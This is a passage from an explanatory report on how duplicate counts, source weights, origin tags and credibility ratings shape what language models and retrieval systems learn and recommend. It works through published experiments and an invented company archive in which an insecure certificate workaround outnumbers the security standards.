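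Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each crawl separately, which in this example would leave the junk share at 17 per cent. This gave them 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of these matched RefinedWeb's performance. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried four lighter ways of removing the duplicates that remained between crawls, such as keeping one page per web address or deleting repeated lines, but all four made the models worse.

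These experiments mainly tested which pages a model should train on, not how often it should train on each. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2 per cent of the 20-trillion-token corpus, so a page that occurs 100 times in the corpus would occur fewer than twice in the sample, on average. A developer who trained on the whole corpus would repeat such pages far more often, and the harm from repetition could offset some of the benefit.

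### Repeating pages according to their number of copies

A developer can also remove all duplicates, record how many copies each page had, and then repeat some pages. Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) did this in *TxT360* with 99 web crawls and 14 selected sources, such as court opinions and old books. The more copies of a page they had found, the more often they repeated it, up to ten times for pages with over 1,000 copies. The corpus has more than 15 trillion tokens, and they report that it outperforms FineWeb on several measures.

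*LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains why TxT360 kept the counts. A page may have many copies because people repost a good article, because Common Crawl collected it repeatedly, or because it is a standard template that appears on millions of sites. Only some of these reasons suggest quality, so the TxT360 team wanted users to be able to choose the weights themselves.

There is little public evidence for the TxT360 weights. In *Upsampling experiment details*, a thread on the corpus's discussion page, egor-pakhomov asked how the team had drawn the 1.5 trillion tokens it compared with FineWeb. A team member thought, but wasn't certain, that they had taken the sample after repeating the pages. If so, the sample was about a tenth of the enlarged corpus, and a page with a weight of three would appear in it 0.3 times on average, and a page with a weight of ten only once. The comparison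 would then suggest that the weights select better pages, but would provide little evidence about the effect of training on the same page ten times.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) based their weights in *FineWeb2* on measurements. They deduplicated the text in each of more than 1,000 languages other than English, then filtered out badly formed pages by checking, for example, how often words repeat, how many lines end in punctuation, and whether a page contains at least two very common words of the language. They then calculated the share of pages the filters removed at each duplicate count.

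For French, the filters removed more pages than average among those with a single copy and among the most heavily copied, and fewer in between. Most of the other languages checked showed the same pattern, though the number of copies at which removals were lowest varied with the size of the corpus.

Their rule turns these removal rates into weights. Let r be the removal rate at a given duplicate count, r_min the lowest such rate, and R the rate for the whole corpus. Pages at the count with the lowest rate receive a weight of 10, so a model trains on them ten times. Pages at any count with a rate above R receive a weight of 1. Between these two points the weight falls gradually. If it falls in a straight line, it is

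10 − 9 × (r − r_min)/(R − r_min).

The removal rates in this table are invented, with R at 40 per cent. The last column contains the TxT360 weights for the same duplicate counts.

| Copies of the page | Removed by the filters | Weight under the FineWeb2 rule | Weight in TxT360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 5.5 | 3 |
| 20 | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| 500 | 35% | 3.25 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 60% | 1 | 10 |

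The two methods differ most in how they treat heavily copied pages. Penedo and colleagues object that TxT360 repeats these pages the most, although they are generally of lower quality. Zyphra, a company that builds training corpora, likewise found that large groups of duplicates usually consist of repeated advertisements, licence templates and similar material. Penedo and colleagues add that fixed thresholds do not transfer well between corpora, because smaller corpora have smaller groups of duplicates.

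The K2 Team used the TxT360 weights to train a model with 70 billion parameters, and its own analysis supports the objection. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that groups of 1,000 or more documents usually contain generic text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, but these documents still received a weight of 10. The effect on the model as a whole was probably negligible, since web pages with more than 1,000 copies and the questions and answers generated from them made up only about 0.01 per cent of the training mixture. But even such a small share could determine the model's answer to a narrow question that few other documents address.

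Penedo and colleagues measured the gain from their own weights by training a model with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens for each of nine languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Thai. They report that the weights generally gave "a strong performance uplift". Deduplication alone had helped some languages much more than others, with no clear pattern, but the weights improved results even for the languages it had barely helped. They had also trained models on pages with particular duplicate counts, and the results closely matched the filters' removal rates. The removal rates are therefore a reasonable guide to which pages raise benchmark scores, and they take much less compute to obtain than a set of trained models.

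### Favouring copied pages without repeating them

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of choosing copied pages from the effect of repeating them. They started with DCLM-baseline, a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens selected by an automatic classifier as the best tenth of a larger one. They reduced it to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. The table gives each model's average score on 22 tasks and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

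| How they chose the text | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep only pages with at least seven copies, one copy of each | 45.8 | 40.0 |

A random sample of this size takes about one document in 28, so a page with 28 copies appears about once, while a page with a single copy has a 1 in 28 chance of appearing. The sample therefore favours copied pages but contains few repeats. Removing duplicates first gives both pages the same chance, and the scores fall. Keeping whole groups of duplicates makes the sample about as repetitive as the full corpus, so the model trains on fewer different pages. That model did no better than guessing on MMLU.

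The last row shows this more directly. Requiring seven copies discarded more than 96 per cent of the documents, yet the model scored about as well as one trained on the random sample. In this corpus, then, the number of copies was useful for choosing pages, even though the copies themselves were harmful.

The duplicate count worked best when combined with the classifier's score. Fang and colleagues ranked every page on both measures and used whichever rank was worse. Taking one copy of each of the best pages gave 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU, the highest scores in the comparison. Choosing by duplicate count alone gave 41.7 and 28.5. Removing duplicates and sampling at random gave exactly the same scores, so the paper may have listed one run twice. If the scores for duplicate count alone are correct, they fit the finding that the most heavily copied pages are often poor.

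Repetition became more useful when good text was scarcer. Fang and colleagues built a smaller pool of 280 billion tokens that was as repetitive as the full corpus and again drew 138 billion from it. Their best result came from repeating the highest-rated pages up to five times and lower-rated ones less often. This scored 41.2, slightly above the 40.4 from using as many different pages as possible.

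The size of these effects is uncertain. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison, the model trained on a random sample of the corpus scored 12.8 points higher on MMLU than the one trained on Zyphra's deduplicated version. With 12-billion-parameter models, the advantage was only 1.5 points. The smaller models scored close to chance, where a modest improvement in the corpus may determine whether a model begins to answer the questions at all. When Fang and colleagues trained the larger models on the same text ten times, the model trained on the deduplicated version scored slightly better on the 22 tasks and slightly worse on MMLU.

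### Keeping the count as a record

When a corpus contains duplicates, random sampling favours pages with more copies, even if nobody checks the duplicate count. *xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025) criticises corpora that benefit from this. Developers who leave some duplicates in a corpus have already chosen to favour frequent pages, and later experiments cannot easily separate the effect of that choice from the effects of other changes. Nijkamp and colleagues suspect that competition encourages the practice, because developers compare new corpora by benchmark scores and the remaining duplicates raise those scores.

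Researchers at Salesforce, training their own models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, recorded how often each document occurred, how many crawls it appeared in (a sign of how long it lasted), and how many different websites carried it. They increased the share of documents that did well on each signal separately, then merged the results so that no one signal dominated. They also kept several versions from each group of near-duplicates, so that a document could be repeated without always using exactly the same words.

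Nijkamp and colleagues say their experiments confirm that frequent documents are often of higher quality, but acknowledge that published formal evidence is limited.

The K2 Team also wants repetition to be deliberate. Unlike the Salesforce team, it keeps only one version from each group, preferring selected sources to ordinary web pages and newer versions to older ones. In an incident archive, preferring newer versions would favor corrected copies of a report.

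The training mixture in *K2-V2* shows roughly how copying relates to one filter's measure of quality. The filter selected about 22 per cent of the web documents as clean and well structured. Pages without copies make up 21 per cent of the selected text and 47 per cent of the other web text. The mixture gives copied pages extra weight, which lowers both figures, but the gap suggests that well-presented pages are much more likely to have copies. *K2-V2* goes further and calls the number of years a document persists a simple but effective sign of quality.

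### What "quality" means in these experiments

In this research, "quality" means either that a page passes automatic filters, which look mainly at language and layout, or that a model trained on such pages scores well on benchmarks. The benchmarks in the FineWeb experiments cover subjects such as school science and everyday common sense. None of the experiments tested whether a model recommended a secure procedure, or whether pages with more copies contained safer instructions. Fang and colleagues warn that their understanding of a model is limited by the quality of the evaluations, and that text about code may differ from general web text.

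The vulnerable file-server snippet would have scored well on most of these signals. It stayed online for years on several well-known websites. The pages were presumably written well enough to pass a filter that checks punctuation and repeated words, but such a filter cannot detect a missing security check. A developer who repeated long-lived, widely copied pages would have increased the snippet's share of the corpus.

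This is consistent with the FineWeb result. In the 2013 crawl, the duplicate count helped separate ordinary articles from advertisements and lists of keywords. Choosing between two tutorials for the same task is a different problem, because both are readable and both may have many copies. People repost a tutorial when it seems to work, and an insecure program often works as well as a secure one. A strong link between copying and quality across the whole web could therefore disappear or reverse among pages that answer the same question.

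The invoicing archive also lacks the large amount of uncopied junk that made full deduplication harmful on the web. Its documents without copies include the repair reports and the security standards, and deduplication makes these relatively more common, as the company wants.

The web weights would undo part of that improvement. TxT360 gives a document with 40 copies a weight of five, while the FineWeb2 rule could give it up to ten. All other documents would count once.

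| Treatment of the 40 copies | Workaround reports | All documents | Workaround share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 40 | 60 | 70 | 86% |
| Keep one | 21 | 31 | 68% |
| Keep one and count it 5 times | 25 | 35 | 71% |
| Keep one and count it 10 times | 30 | 40 | 75% |

The weights could also help the repair. If all eight repair reports also came from one template, counting each template five times instead of once would reduce the workaround's share from 88 per cent to 25 of 32 documents, or 78 per cent. In both cases the weights restore part of any advantage the copies gave, regardless of which advice is better. Fang and colleagues warn more generally that repeating or resampling text in training corpora can contribute to biases.

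Researchers could use recorded duplicate counts to test whether widely copied programs are more or less secure. They could collect the file-server examples from a corpus such as TxT360, group them by duplicate count, attack each program as Akhoundali and colleagues did, and compare the share of vulnerable programs in each group. They should also compare programs of similar length, since short ones may be both more popular and less secure.

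## Weighting sources by reliability

Source weighting makes a document count for more or less depending on who wrote or reviewed it. A duplicate count shows only how often a text occurs. Developers can apply source weights when they train a model or when a RAG system selects and presents passages. In the invoicing archive, two security standards could then count for more than dozens of incident reports.

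### Sampling trusted sources more often

The simplest method is to draw documents from trusted sources more often during training. If every document with continuation A has weight w₁ and every document with continuation B has weight w₂, the loss becomes

L(p) = −w₁n₁ log p − w₂n₂ log(1 − p)

and the same derivation as before puts its minimum at

p = w₁n₁/(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂).

In the burns example, 30 sentences recommended butter and 10 recommended water. Suppose the 10 come from medical websites and the developer samples those sites six times as often. The probability of "butter" then falls from 75 per cent to 30/(30 + 60), or 33 per cent.

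The weight applies to the whole source, so it amplifies the medical sites' mistakes as much as their good advice. It also makes the model train on the same pages more often, which Chudnovsky and colleagues found can itself do harm. Gao, Wettig and colleagues point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) that methods that choose the proportions automatically need an existing list of categories, which is usually coarse. A category such as "web pages" would give a hospital and a folk-remedy blog the same weight.

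### Marking documents with their origin

A developer can instead put each document's origin in front of it during training, for example the name of the website. The model can then learn different probabilities for different origins. When a prompt has no such tag, the probabilities combine:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(origin | question) × P(answer | question, origin),

where the sum runs over all origins.

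Suppose the company tags every document in its archive as an incident report or a security standard, and a model matches the frequencies exactly. Incident reports make up 68 of the 70 documents, and 60 of them recommend the workaround. Without a tag in the prompt, the workaround's probability is

(68/70) × (60/68) + (2/70) × 0 ≈ 86 per cent,

the same as before. If the prompt starts with the tag for a security standard, the probability falls to zero. Tags leave the frequencies unchanged, but they let a developer choose which origin's frequencies the model reproduces. Two standards are far too few to learn this from, so the method suits a huge pretraining corpus better than a small archive.

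Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a tag helps a model learn from the useful part of a mixed corpus. One eighth of the training text was biographies of invented people, and the model trained on each person's facts 100 times. The rest was junk biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average. The junk cut the number of useful facts the model stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20, but only by half when every useful biography began with the same special token. With the token and 300 repetitions, the model stored as much as it did with 100 repetitions and no junk.

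Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can detect which websites are rich in high-quality knowledge and learn from those first, without being told what the source token means. In their experiment, however, the useful biographies differed from the junk mainly in how often they occurred. The result shows that a model can learn which sources contain recurring facts, but not that it can learn which sources are correct. A model might learn just as readily to favor a tagged website that kept repeating one insecure procedure.

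Gao and colleagues tried tags on real web text. For the first 90 per cent of training, each document began with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. They left the names out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests. Ordinary training averaged 55.7 with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. The last stage was essential, since a model trained with names throughout averaged only 50.3.

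One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, so it is the most relevant to bad advice. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with tags, but ordinary training on the extra text also raised it, to 37.8. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the 0.7-point difference is weak evidence that tags make a model more truthful.

Replacing the website names with random strings gave the same average of 56.7, so the model evidently needed only to see which documents came from the same website, not to recognise a reputable name. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations, both consistent with their results. The model may learn to favour useful groups of documents, or it may just organise the text better without learning anything about quality.

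The names did affect the finished model's answers. It answered 54.7 per cent of commonsense questions correctly without a website name in the prompt, 60.9 per cent with the name of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Invented names, such as factquizmaster.com, also improved the average score. Even a false tag can therefore work, so a company should assign tags itself and ignore any that authors write into their documents.

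*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a larger saving. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion without them. Scores for educational quality, and labels for topic and format, did not noticeably speed up training. Gao and colleagues had obtained nearly the full benefit from topics that a language model wrote for each document, perhaps because topics like "technology leader biography" were more specific. The result for quality scores is discouraging for anyone hoping to mark documents simply as reliable or unreliable, but it only concerns how fast a model learns. Neither study tested which of two conflicting claims a model adopts.

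Tags can also make a model worse. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated texts from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. Depending on the experiment, the tags revealed none, one, three or all five choices. Half the training texts had no tag. The researchers then tested whether each model could grammatically continue an untagged text from its beginning.

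| Choices the tags revealed | Success with 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Models trained with detailed tags could not infer the grammar from a five-token prompt, presumably because the tags had often supplied it during training. With longer prompts they matched the model trained without tags, and some did slightly better. Average loss improved only when the tag was also present in the test.

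An engineer who types "certificate error, service down" gives the model few clues about which kind of source to imitate, so a developer who trains with origin tags should probably also add the right tag to the prompt. However, artificial grammars are very different from incident reports, and a final training stage without tags, like the one Gao and colleagues used, might avoid some of the damage.

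### Credibility ratings in fact-checking

A RAG system can use the origin of each passage when it selects documents, ranks them, or presents them to the model. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, compared these options. They took claims that fact-checkers had already judged, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and collected the first ten Google results. Human annotators confirmed that the results conflicted for 287 questions. The correct answer was "no" for 236 of them and "yes" for 51.

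The system split the pages into paragraphs of up to 256 words and normally gave the model the five most relevant. The source ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Ge and colleagues tested these methods, among others:

- **Direct answer:** the model reads all five paragraphs and answers.
- **Majority vote:** the model answers from each paragraph separately, and the most common answer wins.
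- **Source filtering:** the system discards pages from sources with low ratings before it ranks the rest.
- **Credibility weighting:** the system adds 0.8 times a source's credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score.
- **Source descriptions:** each paragraph comes with a description of the outlet, including its owner, bias and failed fact checks.

The table gives accuracy, then macro-F1, both in per cent. Macro-F1 scores the "yes" and "no" answers separately, counting both false alarms and misses, then averages the two scores. The 51 "yes" questions together therefore count as much as the 236 "no" questions.

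| Method | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.0 / 63.8 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.0 / 67.9 |
| Majority vote | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 |
| Source filtering | 69.3 / 63.0 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.3 / 68.2 |
| Credibility weighting | 67.3 / 60.5 | 73.9 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 64.1 |
| Source descriptions | 72.8 / 66.5 | 78.4 / 68.1 | 78.4 / 69.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 76.0 / 65.5 | 72.5 / 64.3 | 73.9 / 68.0 |
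| Reasoning with source descriptions | 78.4 / 66.1 | 72.5 / 67.8 | 77.0 / 72.4 |

Majority vote had the highest accuracy but the lowest F1. Its scores are possible only if it got all 236 "no" questions right and just two of the 51 "yes" questions. It looked accurate because most of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 82.2 per cent of the time. Repetition may not be the only cause of its errors, since a paragraph that never mentions the claim could also produce a "no" vote.

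Filtering changed little. The rating site did not cover every source, so the filter probably left many pages in place. Credibility weighting lowered F1 by 3.4 to 6.2 points in all three models. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible source may not contain the most relevant evidence.

An invented example shows how this could happen in the invoicing archive. Suppose incident reports have a credibility of 0.3 and official standards 0.9.

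| Document | Relevance | Score with credibility weighting |
|---|---|---|
| TLS standard | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.32 |
| Password standard | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.17 |
| Workaround report | 0.90 | 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.14 |
| Repair report | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.04 |

The weighting correctly moves the TLS standard to the top, but it also ranks an irrelevant password standard above the report that explains the repair.

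Source descriptions worked best, raising F1 by 0.3 to 2.7 points when the models answered directly and by 0.6 to 4.5 points when they reasoned first. These gains are modest, since one point of accuracy is about three questions. Ge and colleagues also report a 10-point F1 gain for Llama on a larger set of 611 questions, but their table shows only about three points when both versions use the same answering method.

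Even when the prompt included expert ratings, Llama sometimes followed three low-credibility sources over one authoritative source. The models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Ge and colleagues also tried GPT-4o and found no clear advantage.

### Abstaining when the evidence conflicts

A system can also decline to answer if its evidence is poor. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, trained models to compare what they remember with what the retrieved documents support. Their method makes two estimates, one from the question alone and one from the question with the documents. Each estimate divides a total of 1 between the belief that the evidence supports an answer (S), the belief that it does not (U), and uncertainty. The conflict between them is

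κ = S(memory) × U(documents) + U(memory) × S(documents).

If the estimate from memory has S = 0.7 and U = 0.1, and the estimate with documents has S = 0.1 and U = 0.8, the conflict κ between them is 0.57. If the estimate from memory is instead mostly uncertain, with S = 0.2 and U = 0.1, κ falls to 0.17 for the same documents. Training gives more weight to examples where the conflict is high and the estimate from the documents is fairly certain. When neither the memory nor the documents contain the answer, the model learns to reply "I don't know".

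Shin and colleagues combined the quality of the answers and of the abstentions into one score, where 1 is perfect. On general-knowledge questions, their method scored 0.545 with Qwen3-8B and 0.604 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.465 and 0.524 for an earlier method that also trains models to abstain. With Qwen, nearly all the improvement came from better answers, and abstention hardly changed.

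ERA does not account for who wrote a document. If pretraining and the retrieved reports both favour the TLS workaround, κ will probably be low and the assistant will have no reason to abstain.

### Adding vetted knowledge to the prompt

A developer can add a second collection that experts have checked instead of ranking the documents already in the first. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeGuarder, a system that does this for programming assistants that retrieve code examples. CodeGuarder builds its security collection from 12,053 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Each entry describes what the code does, why it was vulnerable and how developers fixed it. The system splits a request into smaller steps, finds entries for each step, and adds those for the five riskiest steps to the prompt.

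Lin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in four programming languages. The table gives the average percentage of programs in which an automatic detector found no flaw.

| Code examples available to the assistant | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired code only | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Also five vulnerable examples chosen to match each request | 50.6% | 66.5% |
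| Also vulnerable examples of common functions | 60.1% | 73.2% |

The second row most resembles the invoicing archive, because the bad examples closely match the request. The models wrote safer code with the security entries in the prompt than with only repaired examples. The paper's advertised improvements of 20 to 32 per cent are relative, and the absolute gains are 12 to 16 percentage points.

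CodeGuarder did little against path traversal, the flaw in the file-server snippet. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, it prevented an average of 8 per cent of these vulnerabilities, compared with 36 per cent of database injections and 89 per cent of one class of memory error. Lin and colleagues suspect gaps in the security collection. The ranking may also contribute, because it rates a step as risky if language models often make the related mistake. Its list consists mainly of memory and arithmetic errors, the most common of which has a weight of 0.40. Path traversal is not on the list and gets the default weight of 0.01, so the ranking could drop the warning the programmer needs.

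The wording of security advice matters too. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) cites earlier work in which standard descriptions of software weaknesses did not make code much safer. Its method uses a language model to turn 704 vulnerabilities and their fixes into specific guidelines, such as which function to replace with which, and adds short examples of secure code. Averaged over six models, the share of programs that were both secure and working was 4.8 percentage points higher than with the next best method. A company standard should probably be just as specific. "Install the company's certificate in the machine's shared store" gives a model more detail than "services must validate certificates".

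### Weights in the invoicing archive

Suppose each of the company's two security standards counts as w reports. The archive has 60 workaround reports and eight repair reports, so the workaround's share is

60/(60 + 8 + 2w).

The safe side's total equals the workaround's when 8 + 2w = 60, so w = 26. Deduplication leaves only 21 workaround reports, so the condition becomes 8 + 2w = 21 and w = 6.5.

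| Weight of each standard | Workaround share with duplicates | Workaround share after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/70 = 86% | 21/31 = 68% |
| 6.5 | 60/81 = 74% | 21/42 = 50% |
| 15 | 60/98 = 61% | 21/59 = 36% |
| 26 | 60/120 = 50% | 21/81 = 26% |

With a weight of 15, the workaround keeps its majority if the duplicates remain and loses it if they are removed. The two remedies work best together because deduplication lowers the weight needed. Any fixed weight will eventually be too low, however, because every new workaround report raises the break-even weight by half a point. After 30 more incidents, the company would need w = 41 with duplicates. Without them, the break-even weight would be 21.5 if deduplication kept all 30 new reports.

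These shares do not guarantee what an assistant will recommend. At w = 26 with duplicates, the workaround has 50 per cent, the standards 43 per cent and the repair 7 per cent. A model that matched these frequencies and treated each as a single answer would still output the workaround at temperature zero. At w = 15 after deduplication, it would output the standards, which have 51 per cent. But the standards only forbid the workaround, and an engineer whose service is still down might use it anyway.

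In retrieval, a weight affects whether a document appears at all. Suppose the search draws five passages at random in proportion to their weights. At w = 15 with duplicates, the probability that neither standard appears is

(68/98) × (67/97) × (66/96) × (65/95) × (64/94) ≈ 0.15,

down from 0.86 without weighting. After deduplication it is about 0.02.

But a standard fills only one place, however high its weight. If both standards appear, an assistant that follows the majority will still recommend the workaround whenever workaround reports take the other three places. With duplicates, this happens with probability

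(60/68) × (59/67) × (58/66) ≈ 0.68,

and after deduplication with probability (21/29) × (20/28) × (19/27) ≈ 0.36. The assistant also has to learn from the prompt that two of its passages are official standards, which is what the source descriptions did in Ge and colleagues' experiment.

### Rules that do not rely on counting

Whether an engineer may switch off certificate verification does not depend on how many have done so. The company could therefore label the action in each report as temporary, approved or forbidden:

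> Action: switched off certificate verification. Status: forbidden. See the current TLS standard.

The security team would make one decision for each action. It would approve installing the missing certificate, and it might label restarting a service that is running out of memory as temporary, with a deadline for finding the cause. Software could apply each decision to every report that contains the same line of configuration, but someone would have to check the reports that describe the action in other words. Actions nobody has reviewed should have their own label, so that the assistant doesn't treat a missing label as approval.

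Each label should also link to the current standard. If the standard changes, the system can look up the new status when it answers, and nobody has to edit 60 old reports. The label should be in the same passage as the action, so a search returns both.

The assistant should retrieve the relevant standard regardless of its rank. If the system correctly identifies which standard applies, the chance that the prohibition is missing falls from 86 per cent to zero. A separate program could then check the assistant's draft for forbidden actions, but it might miss one in an unfamiliar form.

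These labels should go in the prompt, because Mayne and colleagues found that warnings in training data did little. The company should therefore leave reports of forbidden actions out of fine-tuning or rewrite them. The scheme is a proposal, and a trial on real incidents would have to measure whether it prevents insecure steps and whether it slows recovery.

### Objections to ranking sources

Whoever sets the weights may have poor or biased judgement. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the ratings carries over into their system. Ordinary readers may not judge sources any better. Annotators judged as trustworthy about 70 per cent of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check considered unreliable. Automatic ratings matched expert ones only 70 per cent of the time, and an overrated website led the system to give a wrong answer about the British budget deficit.

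Even if a corpus has no explicit weights, a source's weight still depends on how many copies of it the corpus contains. Publishing a list of weights at least lets people see and challenge the choices. This is a good reason to make weights explicit, but it doesn't show that any particular ranking is right.

Official documents can also be wrong. The vulnerable file server stayed in a Mozilla document for years, and weighting that source highly would have spread the flaw further. A company can reduce this risk by giving each standard a review date and lowering its weight once the date has passed. Favouring all recent documents would not work in the invoicing archive, where the newest ones may be further reports of the workaround.

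Sources often disagree for reasons other than unreliability. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) examined the search results for 458 questions. Outdated information caused the disagreement in 62 cases, differing opinions or research findings in 115, and misinformation in only five. In another 115, the answers differed but were compatible. The researchers selected questions likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions do not describe searches in general. Each type of disagreement needs a different response. If two credible studies disagree, for example, the assistant should report both, because a ranking that picks one would hide the disagreement.

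Ranking can also hide correct minority views. Most rankings would have given very little weight to the 2012 comment that warned about the file server, and filtering would have removed it. A better rule is to keep dissenting documents available and give extra weight to evidence that others can check, such as a working demonstration of an attack.

Finally, a source may be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Ge and colleagues gave each outlet a single rating, and they list this among the limitations of their study. Separate ratings for each subject would be more accurate, but each would rest on fewer documents. In a small archive, it may be enough to rate sources separately by type of question. For example, the security team decides whether an engineer may switch verification off, but the engineers who wrote the eight repair reports are the better source on which certificate file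 the invoicing service needs.
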